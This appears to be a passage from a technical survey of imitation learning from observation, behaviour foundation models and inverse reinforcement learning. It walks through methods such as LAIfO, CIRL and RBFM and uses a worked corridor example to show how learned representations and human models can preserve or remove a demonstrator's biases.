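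In this example, being at the target reveals about 0.2 bits about the source. DisentanGAIL allows $\phi$ to carry up to 0.99 bits, which is more than enough for this information. But this limit also allows a lot of information about appearance, since a $\phi$ from which the source could be identified correctly 99.9% of the time would still satisfy it. A second limit compensates for this, using images of both agents behaving randomly instead of attempting the task. Any difference between the two agents' images should then come from appearance or body, so DisentanGAIL requires $\phi$ to carry almost no information about the source on these images (at most 0.001 bits).

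On the simulated reaching task, an unprotected discriminator scored 0.20 after a change of appearance. The first limit alone raised the score to 0.59, and both limits together raised it to 0.89. On a simulated pushing task in which the demonstrator's arm differed in shape and colour, the score was 0.66 without protection and 0.90 with both limits. Scores were lower on two walking tasks, at 0.75 and 0.71. These figures are all averages of the best performance each run had reached so far, which inflates the scores of every method.

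Cetin and Celiktutan also examined what $\phi$ had learned, by pairing images from the two agents whose representations were most similar. The features it kept were sensible, though nobody had programmed them in. In the reaching task, $\phi$ kept the position of the arm's tip but not the angles of its segments. In the pushing task, it kept the location of the object and the position and orientation of the hand. For the walking robots, it kept the joints that both bodies could move, along with height and position relative to the floor tiles.

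Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, had a different reason for not matching pixels directly. A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so it is an incomplete record of the state. Their algorithm, LAIfO, computes $\phi$ from several recent frames and runs the discriminator, the policy and the critic (the network that predicts future reward) on the result. Only the critic's errors train $\phi$, not the losses of the discriminator or policy, so $\phi$ keeps what is useful for predicting reward, including motion.

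LAIfO came close to the demonstrator's score on most of 13 simulated tasks, but reached only about 60% and 54% of it on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. PatchAIL, which matches raw pixels, did about as well on many tasks but took longer. On the 11 tasks where their times could be compared, LAIfO reached three quarters of the demonstrator's score in 15% to 90% of the time PatchAIL needed.

LAIfO assumes that both agents act in the same world under the same camera and lighting. Its successor, C-LAIfO, drops the assumption about appearance but still requires the same body and physics. As Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis explain in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2025), an image contains some information that bears on completing the task and some that only distracts. To separate them, C-LAIfO takes a short sequence of the imitator's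 own frames and makes two randomly altered copies, for example with different brightness. It then trains $\phi$ to give the two copies similar representations and to keep other sequences apart:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\eta\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\eta\big)}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the representations of the two copies, and the sum runs over all the other altered sequences in the batch. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ measures the angle between two representations, and $\eta$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z_j$ resembles $z_i$ much more than the other representations do.

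The alterations therefore determine what $\phi$ discards. When only the lighting differed, C-LAIfO scored 895, while LAIfO scored 65 with the same altered images but without this loss. With a broader change of appearance, C-LAIfO scored 509 and LAIfO 206, and C-LAIfO's results varied widely between runs. DisentanGAIL scored around 30 in both tests, far below its results on its own tasks.

In a separate comparison with a demonstrator that scored 950, C-LAIfO reached 808 with brightness changes, 113 with no alterations, and 97 with a mixture of brightness, colour and geometric changes. Geometric changes alter where objects appear in the image, so they may have made $\phi$ discard position as well, although the experiment didn't test each kind of change separately. Giammarino and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of alterations the method's main limitation. Because the contrastive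 training uses only the imitator's own images, an engineer has to know before training begins how the demonstrator's images differ from them.

### Aligning videos of people and robots

The C-LAIfO tests changed colours and lighting in simulation. Several papers from 2026 address the larger gap between a person and a robot, mostly using action labels. *LACE* (2026) aligns images of human and robot hands by matching body parts one to one, on the grounds that a finger of a dexterous robot hand corresponds to a human finger. It assumes that people and robots share the same set of actions, and its demonstrations record those actions. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) starts from labelled expert data. Its policy learns by cloning and also learns to predict descriptions of the scene that stay the same across bodies.

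Some methods change the images themselves. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (2026) describes systems that erase the person from a video and draw a robot in their place. *EasyMimic* (2026) uses simple rendering to standardise the look of the hand and converts the hand's path into robot commands. It warns that more elaborate editing can involve complex rendering and a lot of computation. The problem is easier between two robots because a simulator can render both in the same pose. *UniLatent* (2026) uses pairs of these renderings to align the images of two robot arms without demonstrations on the second.

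*BATCH* (2026) aligns videos in time. It learns a representation in which frames from the same stage of a task lie close together, then pairs the frames of a human video and a robot video in order, allowing for different speeds. The aligned trajectories help to train a single policy.

An alignment that stretches time helps when a robot is slower than a person, but it also removes information about pace that may matter. If a person stops for two seconds, the alignment can pair the whole pause with one moment of the robot's motion. This is useful if the person was unsure where to put a cup, but if they were waiting for hot oil to settle, the robot needs to wait too.

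### When a match in $\phi$ preserves the return

Whether it is safe to discard something depends on the reward. Suppose the reward depends only on what $\phi$ keeps, so that $r(s)=g(\phi(s))$ for some function $g$. Adding up the visitation of all states that share a representation gives

$$d^\pi_\phi(z)=\sum_{s:\,\phi(s)=z} d^\pi(s),
\qquad
J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_z d^\pi_\phi(z)\,g(z).$$

If the reward depends on the state only through the learned representation $\phi$, two policies with the same distribution over $\phi$ have the same return, however different their raw states are. If the reward differs between two states with the same representation, the imitator can replace one with the other and still match the demonstrator perfectly, but get a higher or lower return.

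A small dependence on discarded details does limited harm. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let them differ by at most $\delta$ between states with the same representation. If $\mathrm{TV}_\phi$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions over $\phi$, the earlier return bound becomes

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi^E)\big|\le\frac{\mathrm{TV}_\phi+\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Even a perfect match in $\phi$ therefore leaves room for a difference of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

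For the simulated reaching arm, a $\phi$ that keeps the position of the tip and drops the angles of the segments works if the reward depends only on the tip's position. If there is a cup near the elbow, two postures with the same tip position can have very different rewards. In *Imitation from Observation With Bootstrapped Contrastive Learning* (Sonwa, Hansen and Belilovsky, 2023), the imitator is rewarded for being close to the demonstrator in a learned representation of whole video sequences. It took a different path from the demonstrator and held its gripper open wider, but this was harmless because it still closed the drawer. The representation may have given the gripper little weight, or training may have stopped short of a full match.

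Giammarino and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for LAIfO. It covers any reward that depends on the true state and the next one, but it requires $\phi$ to retain everything that the history of images reveals about the true state. Such a representation also retains every habit of the demonstrator that affects the state and shows in the images. The bound is also relative to the demonstrator's return. In *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2020) prove that a representation learned from demonstrators of several related tasks can reduce the number of demonstrations needed for a new task, even if the demonstrations don't include actions. Their guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator of the new task, whose performance the imitator nearly matches.

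### The two corridors again

In the delivery example, the over-cautious person takes the long corridor (return 6) instead of the short one (return 10) on 80% of trips. Suppose $\phi$ records only whether the parcel is waiting, on its way or delivered, and both corridors take the same time, though the long one might use more energy. Every mixture of the two routes then has the same distribution over $\phi$. The robot no longer has to copy the detour, but it can match perfectly whether it earns 10 or 6. Nothing in the objective favours the better route, so the outcome depends on where training started or on an additional reward, such as a penalty for energy use.

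If the short corridor is also quicker, $\phi$ would have to discard pace as well as route to leave the robot completely free to take it. Suppose the short corridor takes 10 steps and the long one 20, with $\gamma=0.9$. The person then has about 17% of their visitation in the "delivered" state, and a robot that always takes the short corridor has 35%. The match in $\phi$ is no longer perfect, so training will push the robot to slow down. It could restore the "delivered" share by taking the short corridor and waiting for seven steps, which would copy the person's delay but not their caution.

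Now suppose the person usually avoids the short corridor because it runs past a ward where patients are sleeping. Accounting for the noise lowers that corridor's return to 3, so the person averages $0.8\times6+0.2\times3=5.4$. A robot that always takes the short corridor earns 3, yet it still matches the person perfectly under the same $\phi$. A better $\phi$ would leave out the corridor but include how much noise reaches the patients. To build it, an engineer would need to know that the person was avoiding noise.

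None of the four methods above checks for such reasons, and most would probably keep the route. In LWAIL, getting from the middle of one corridor to the middle of the other takes a long time, so $\phi$ places the two points far apart. A perfect match then copies the person's 80% and earns 6.8 in the original example.

Suppose the robot trained with DisentanGAIL always takes the short corridor. The corridor in an image then gives about 0.6 bits of information about whether the image shows the robot or the person. This is well within the limit of 0.99, and it helps the discriminator. Training therefore favours keeping the route in $\phi$ precisely when the robot departs from the person's habit. The limit on random behaviour doesn't prevent this, because agents that move at random use both corridors.

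LAIfO trains $\phi$ to predict the discriminator's reward, so $\phi$ will tend to keep information about the route if the reward depends on it. C-LAIfO discards whatever its alterations change. Changing the brightness normally leaves the route information in $\phi$, because brightness has nothing to do with the choice of corridor. But if the two corridors look the same except for wall colour, colour changes could remove that information, which would accidentally free the robot from copying the detour.

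The experiments didn't test these predictions. LWAIL's walking demonstrator came from D4RL's expert data. Cetin and Celiktutan trained "expert" agents as demonstrators, and so did Giammarino and colleagues for both of their algorithms. The results are good evidence that a learned representation can help an imitator follow a competent demonstrator despite an unfamiliar start or a change of lighting, and to some extent a different body. But none of the demonstrators had a consistent error, so the results don't show how often $\phi$ discards one. An engineer who wanted $\phi$ to remove a bias would first have to know which part of the behaviour was the bias.

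## Inferring the task instead of copying the path

The over-cautious person in the delivery example wants the parcel to arrive, and the detour is only their way of getting it there. A robot that inferred this aim from the recording could choose its own route and earn 10 instead of 6.8. It would then have to perform the task, even if the task was new to it.

*Behaviour foundation models* are meant for the second part. Such a model trains in one environment without any reward and learns a family of policies. A short list of numbers, the *task vector* $z$, selects one of them. For example, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues used motion-capture recordings without actions to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid. It can track a movement, reach a goal or maximise a reward specified after training.

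### One network for many tasks

These models learn the *successor measure*, the discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$ if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s')=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s'\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, an arm that reaches the bowl after ten steps and stays there makes about 3.5 discounted visits to the bowl. Multiplying visits by rewards gives the expected return from that point on, usually written $Q$:

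$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

The measure doesn't depend on the reward, so an agent can learn it before anyone chooses a task. But every policy has its own measure, and a large world has too many pairs of states to list. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, therefore split it into two learned functions, $F$ and $B$, which output vectors of the same length:

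$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

$F$ summarises where the policy $\pi_z$ goes from here, $B$ describes each state as a destination, and $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the pretraining data. (LWAIL's representation comes from a similar product.) Substituting this into the formula for $Q$ gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,\qquad z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big].$$

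The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. If $z=z_r$, this product is the policy's own $Q$-function for the reward $r$, so the policy is greedy with respect to its own expected return and therefore optimal. An engineer can get a policy for a new reward just by averaging $B$ over sample states, weighted by the reward.

In practice the result is approximate. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact factorisation needs vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and a real robot arm has infinitely many. With shorter vectors, the error in $Q$ can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes a loss of spatial precision called "reward blurring", which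 it attributes to the linear link between reward and task vector.

Training can also be unstable because $F$ and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues remove this dependence by learning the state visits of one fixed policy, which raised performance by 24% on average over ten simulated domains.

### Turning a demonstration into a task vector

A recording contains no reward, so Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, construct one from it. They set $r(s)=d^E(s)/\rho(s)$, which is high in states that the demonstrator visits more often than the pretraining data does. Then $\rho$ cancels out:

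$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\frac{d^E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,B(s)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^E}\big[B(s)\big].$$

The task vector is just the average of $B$ over the recorded states. This shortcut needs no actions, no discriminator and no further training.

In a test on 21 simulated tasks, with one recording per task from a trained policy, the shortcut reached 68.8% of the demonstrator's return and took less than five seconds. The best conventional method reached 70.0% but needed about seven hours of training per task. Pirotta and colleagues also searched for the task vector whose policy best matches the demonstrator's average features. This method, which is closer to visitation matching, reached 50.9%.

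A method that copies the path scored highest, at 76.6%. At every step, it sets the task vector to reach the state ten steps ahead in the recording. Following the path therefore worked better than summarising it as one task when the demonstrator was competent, but this advantage disappeared when the robot started from different states.

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) extended the shortcut to videos of other bodies. It replaces each video frame with the most similar image from the robot's own data, then averages the features of the matching states. A language model compared the behaviour that RLZero and SMODICE produced from 17 clips, some from YouTube and some AI-generated. It rated RLZero's better in 80% of comparisons for a two-dimensional humanoid and in all of them for a three-dimensional one.

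RLZero can also start from a text instruction by generating a video first. On 25 such tasks, it beat a baseline in 83.2% of comparisons, while GenRL, which trains a new policy for each instruction, beat the same baseline in 76.8%. GenRL took three to five hours per task, and RLZero took about 25 seconds. The image matching sometimes picked up on the background or confused a robot's head with its legs.

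Most of the 17 clips showed poses, such as a plank or a handstand. These suit the shortcut because the person spends nearly the whole recording in the goal state. Routes are harder because a policy that maximises the constructed reward moves to high-reward states and stays there if it can, rather than matching how often the demonstrator visited each state.

In the corridor example, suppose the short route takes 10 steps, the long one takes 20, each recording lasts 50 steps, and the pretraining data covers every place equally. The delivery point takes up 64% of the recorded time, and no other place takes up more than 2%. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy for this reward takes the short corridor every time, so the shortcut removes the detour. But if each recording stops at the moment of delivery, the delivery point gets no more reward than the entrance hall that every trip passes through,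 so the robot does best by waiting in the hall.

### The objection from states that are easy to reach

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that the shortcut can infer the wrong task even if the pretrained model is perfect. In its two-state counterexample, the agent starts in $s_1$, where one action keeps it in place and the other moves it to $s_2$ with probability one half. It can never leave $s_2$.

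A demonstrator who wants to be in $s_2$ always tries to move there. With $\gamma=0.5$, two thirds of its visitation is still in $s_1$, because every run begins there and some attempts fail. If these shares serve as rewards, $s_1$ gives 0.67 per step and $s_2$ only 0.33, so the best policy is never to try to leave $s_1$.

In this example the error occurs for any discount factor below 2/3. Engineers usually choose one much closer to 1, but the error can still occur if the goal is harder to reach. At $\gamma=0.98$, $s_1$ has the larger share if each attempt succeeds less than about 2% of the time.

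The proof uses the visit shares as rewards, whereas the formula from Pirotta and colleagues divides them by $\rho$. The two agree if the pretraining data covers both states equally. Suppose instead that the data comes from an agent that starts in $s_1$ and picks actions at random. At $\gamma=0.5$, 80% of its visitation is in $s_1$ and 20% is in $s_2$. The ratios are then 0.83 and 1.67, and the shortcut infers the right task. But data from long runs would come mostly from $s_2$, since no run can leave it, and dividing by $\rho$ would make the error worse. The division helps only if the data happens to reflect how easy each state is to reach.

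Wantlin and colleagues object more broadly to inferring tasks from matched visits, but their counterexample doesn't support the broader claim. Staying put gives $s_1$ all of the visitation, while trying to move gives it two thirds, exactly matching the demonstrator. A search for the policy with the best-matching visits would therefore choose correctly.

### Subtracting what any path would score

The proposed correction starts from the standard model of a noisily rational person, who is more likely to take paths with a higher total reward. Let $r_g$ be the reward for reaching a goal $g$, and let $p_0(\tau)$ be the part of a path's probability that comes from the starting state and the physics. Then

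$$p(\tau\mid g)=\frac{1}{Z_g}\,p_0(\tau)\,e^{\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)},\qquad Z_g=\sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\,e^{\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The *normaliser* $Z_g$ makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. It is large if most paths score well for $g$, as they do when $g$ is easy to reach. By Bayes' rule, the evidence for a goal is

$$\log p(g\mid\tau)=\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g+\log p(g)+\text{constant}.$$

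Suppose a person walks through a hospital's central hub to a distant storeroom. The path scores 2 if the goal was the hub and 1.5 if it was the storeroom, so the raw scores favour the hub. But almost any walk through the hospital passes the hub, and few reach the storeroom. Let the log normalisers be 2 for the hub and 0.5 for the storeroom. Subtracting them leaves 0 for the hub and 1 for the storeroom. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the storeroom's probability is 73%, compared with 38% without the normalisers.

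Adding up all possible paths is rarely feasible, so Wantlin and colleagues' method, CIRL, learns the correction from practice:

1. Choose a state that the agent has rarely visited as the goal.
2. Run the current policy towards this goal and store the path.
3. Improve the policy at reaching goals.
4. Train a second network to guess the goal from the path.

Paths to many goals pass through the hub, so the second network learns that a visit to the hub is weak evidence about the goal. After training, it infers a goal from a single demonstration, and the policy goes there.

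Wantlin and colleagues prove that this training recovers the right probabilities for the demonstrator's goals. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, that CIRL's own policy has become ideal in the same sense, and that each goal is as common in training as among demonstrators. The last condition is hard to meet, since CIRL chooses its practice goals by exploring. The network's guess also has a single bell-shaped peak, so if a path fits two distant rooms equally well, the peak may lie between them.

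### How much of CIRL's lead comes from better inference

The main tests used a reaching arm, a pushing arm and a four-legged robot called Ant. A trained policy gave one demonstration of how to reach each of 2,000 goals. CIRL earned a larger share of the demonstrator's return than the forward-backward model of Touati and Ollivier in every environment, even when that model was pretrained on 2,000 of the demonstrator's own trajectories. Wantlin and colleagues present the scores as charts and trained each policy with one random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

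Much of CIRL's lead comes from better policies rather than better inference. When both methods took the last recorded state as the goal, the forward-backward model reached only a small fraction of CIRL's score. The model scored higher with CIRL's inferred goal than with the last state or an average of $B$, which supports the objection, but its score was still below CIRL's.

CIRL's inference network also uses the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't contain. A version could use only states, but the tests don't show how well it would work.

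Some tasks, such as running forward, have no final state. Wantlin and colleagues handled these by adding the velocity of the robot's body to the goal, so that "moving forward at this speed" became a goal. CIRL then came closer than the older models to demonstrators that ran, jumped and flipped. However, the engineer had to know that velocity mattered, and practice took 600 million steps, compared with 30 million when Ant's goal was a position on the ground.

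### Wrong destinations and habitual detours

CIRL's demonstrators were competent and had the kind of goals it is designed to infer. The experiments didn't include a biased person, though CIRL's assumptions suggest what would happen with one.

If the diner heads for the closed noodle shop, CIRL would infer that the shop is the goal and send the robot there by an efficient route. The normaliser doesn't help, because the shop isn't easy to reach by accident. More recordings would make the error worse. If each one raises the log-odds of the shop over an open restaurant by 1, as in the storeroom example, ten independent recordings give odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the shop. None of them shows the state the diner wanted, which was sitting in front of a bowl of noodles.

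Habitual detours are less of a problem if they are equally unlikely for every plausible goal. Suppose the long corridor has a probability of 0.2 whether the person is heading for the delivery point or for the room next door. That 0.2 cancels when CIRL compares the two goals. If the rest of the path identifies the delivery point, the robot can go there by the short corridor.

The detour causes trouble when it passes another possible goal, such as a café. Suppose someone going to the café would take the long corridor with probability 0.9 but walk on past the café with probability only 0.05. For someone making a delivery, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.95. The products are 0.045 for the café and 0.19 for the delivery, so the delivery is ahead by about four to one. Now suppose the person habitually stops outside the café for two steps, each three times as likely if the café is the goal. Relative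 to the delivery's 0.19, the café's product rises ninefold to 0.405, which puts the café ahead by about two to one.

A goal defined only as a location also leaves out good reasons for the route, such as avoiding the patients asleep beside the short corridor. CIRL could infer the delivery point correctly and still send the robot past them, unless the goal could also cover noise and CIRL inferred from the path that the demonstrator was trying to be quiet.

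### When the robot's physics change

A robot can fail at a correctly inferred task if the physics has changed since pretraining. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, tested this on 12 tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, four-legged robot and cheetah. They pretrained each model under normal physics and gave it four demonstrations per task. They then changed the physics for the test, for example by doubling the walker's mass, softening the ground under the four-legged robot and weakening the cheetah's motors.

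Their method keeps the pretrained model fixed and changes only how it chooses $z$. (*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) also refines the task vector of a fixed model, but uses rewards to do so.) Ordinary inference picks the $z$ whose actions differ least from the demonstrator's on average. Robust inference accounts for how changed physics may make some demonstrated states more common, and picks the $z$ with the smallest error in the worst case.

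For example, suppose one task vector has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 1 in four equally common states, and another has an error of 0.3 in all of them. The first has the lower average error, 0.25. But if half the weight can move to the worst state, its average rises to 0.75, while the second stays at 0.3. RBFM-Light, the simpler of the two versions, guards against shifts like this. RBFM-Heavy covers only shifts that some change in the physics could produce, so it guards against fewer impossible cases.

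Over five random seeds, RBFM-Light and RBFM-Heavy generally kept higher returns than ordinary inference as the changes grew, and RBFM-Heavy did best. With moderate extra joint friction, the cheetah's return fell almost to zero under ordinary inference but remained substantial under RBFM-Heavy. Inference took one minute for the ordinary method, five for RBFM-Light and ten for RBFM-Heavy. Robust methods that train a new policy for each task took more than five hours.

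Robust inference could not make the four-legged robot succeed when its motor commands were too limited for the task. Robust inference also depended on good pretraining. With 100,000 recorded moves, the methods did not clearly differ, and a consistent difference appeared only with a million.

Agrawal and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a pretrained behaviour foundation model, so the demonstrators had no human habits. Their method also needs the demonstrator's actions. When a person makes occasional slips, a policy for the right task will often differ most from the demonstrator at those slips, and the worst case adds weight to those states. At the setting used in the experiments, RBFM-Light can move up to 80% of the weight to them, which could push the task vector towards reproducing the mistakes.

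## Telling a demonstrator's bias from its goals

CIRL would send the robot to the closed noodle shop because it assumes that people head for what they want, apart from random errors. With a better model of the diner's mistake, a robot might go to an open restaurant instead. Similarly, a robot with an accurate model of how much caution distorted the choice of route could correct for it and take the short corridor.

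*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Every such method needs a model of how behaviour follows from reward, and this model determines what counts as a mistake.

### Three models of choice

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three most common models:

- *Optimality*: the person always takes one of the best available actions.
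- *Boltzmann rationality*: the model of random slips from the first section, with the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.
- *Maximum causal entropy*: the person maximises $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t+\alpha H_t)\big]$, where $H_t$ measures how unpredictable their choices are. They want reward, but also get a bonus for acting randomly.

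Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy differ when one choice leads to others. Suppose one door leads to a single prize worth 1, and another leads to a choice of one prize from ten, each worth 0.5. With $\beta=1$, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the first door 62% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, a person who maximises causal entropy picks the second door 86% of the time, because choosing among ten prizes allows much more randomness.

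The over-cautious person takes the long corridor on 80% of trips. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1$,

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}=e^{\,v_{\text{long}}-v_{\text{short}}},\qquad v_{\text{long}}-v_{\text{short}}=\log 4\approx 1.39.$$

The learner concludes that the long corridor is worth 1.39 more, when it is worth 4 less. A robot that maximises this inferred reward always takes the long corridor and earns 6, less than the 6.8 it would earn by copying the person. Maximum causal entropy with $\alpha=1$ gives the same answer, since no further choices follow. If the learner instead assumes the person is optimal, it must conclude that the two corridors are equally good, because an optimal person would otherwise use only one of them.

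An exaggerated fear of collision explains the data equally well. Suppose a collision reduces a route's value by 50, and the person overestimates its probability in the short corridor by about 10.8 percentage points. The short corridor then seems worth 4.61 instead of 10, which is 1.39 less than the long corridor's 6, so the model again predicts an 80 to 20 split. More recordings, however many, would confirm the split without favouring either explanation. Yet the robot should take the long corridor if the person values it more, and the short one if they only overestimate the risk.

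### Any reward fits any behaviour

The problem goes well beyond fear of collisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi=p(R)$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs, but a learner observes only $\pi$.

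For every reward function, some planner fits the observed policy. The proof is trivial: take a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. In the corridor example, all of these people behave identically:

- someone who chooses sensibly and values the long corridor by 1.39 more
- someone who values the short corridor at 10 and the long one at 6, but is *anti-rational* and picks worse options more often ($\beta\approx-0.35$)
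- someone who wants nothing and follows a habit.

A demonstrator's behavior can always be explained by anti-rationality instead. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$, so a rational person who wants something acts the same way as an anti-rational person who wants the opposite. Observing the demonstrator in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because an anti-rational person can be anti-rational in all of them.

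Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data, does not rule out the pair in which the person wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program for the person's policy is 10,000 characters long, no pair that fits can have a much shorter program, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. The pair in which the person wants nothing needs only a line or so more than the policy, so it is about as simple as any pair that fits.

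A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and program length also depends on the programming language. But the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it differs from the sensible explanation by only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish them.

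### Assumptions and evidence from outside the behaviour

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of reasonable behaviour. An engineer can build some of them into a learning system. For example, the engineer can safely assume that a person carrying parcels is not trying to deliver them as badly as possible.

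That rules out the anti-rational explanation but not the one based on fear. To tell fear from preference, a learner needs a more specific assumption or another kind of evidence, such as people's rankings of demonstrations.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of other evidence with a poker hand. Alice holds very strong cards, Bob bets as if his were even stronger, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. She would call in either case, though the two goals are opposite. If Alice were a program, an engineer could read the code to see whether it computed the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided the names in it meant what they seemed to mean. If Alice is human, an observer could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting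 that would again require assumptions about people.

### How wrong the model can be

Any model of human error will be at least slightly wrong, so its usefulness depends on how well it works despite that. *Misspecification* is the difference between the assumed model and the person's real behaviour. Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate worked out which kinds of misspecification are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

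| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes the best actions most often in every state | If only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only $\alpha$ is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the safest of the three. A wrong $\beta$ does little harm because it only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the person's true $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers reward differences twice as large as the real ones but keeps the rewards in the same order.

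The Boltzmann model finds the optimal policies under the same condition that makes a majority vote work. If a person takes the better corridor only 20% of the time, the model therefore does no better than always taking the more common route.

No standard model guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions. Suppose a shop one step away has a snack worth 1, and a restaurant ten steps away has a meal worth 3. An impatient person with $\gamma=0.8$ goes to the shop. A learner that assumes $\gamma=0.99$ and optimal behaviour infers that the meal is worth at most 1.09, so it sends even a patient robot to the shop. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

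These results concern exact agreement, so they leave open whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how much misspecification researchers must remove before they can trust the inferred reward.

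### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a similar negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, they construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but causes a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible.

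The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has one unknown parameter $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is narrow enough, this barely changes the overall distribution. But the recorded number is then overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is below 0.001, and a learner using the standard model misses that evidence.

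Real people are unlikely to behave like this, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that excludes such cases. They require the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, so that it curves downwards by at least some constant $c$. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. Under this condition,

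$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real policy and the assumed one. With $c=0.5$ and an average divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

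Some simple navigation tasks violate the condition. The bound can also be very loose when written in terms of a specific bias. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of their actions, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most $2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error in those beliefs, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 100,000.

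Their experiments are more encouraging than this number. In grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The researchers trained a policy to imitate ten people who had played a version of the game. These players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this human policy, the error in the inferred position shrank smoothly.

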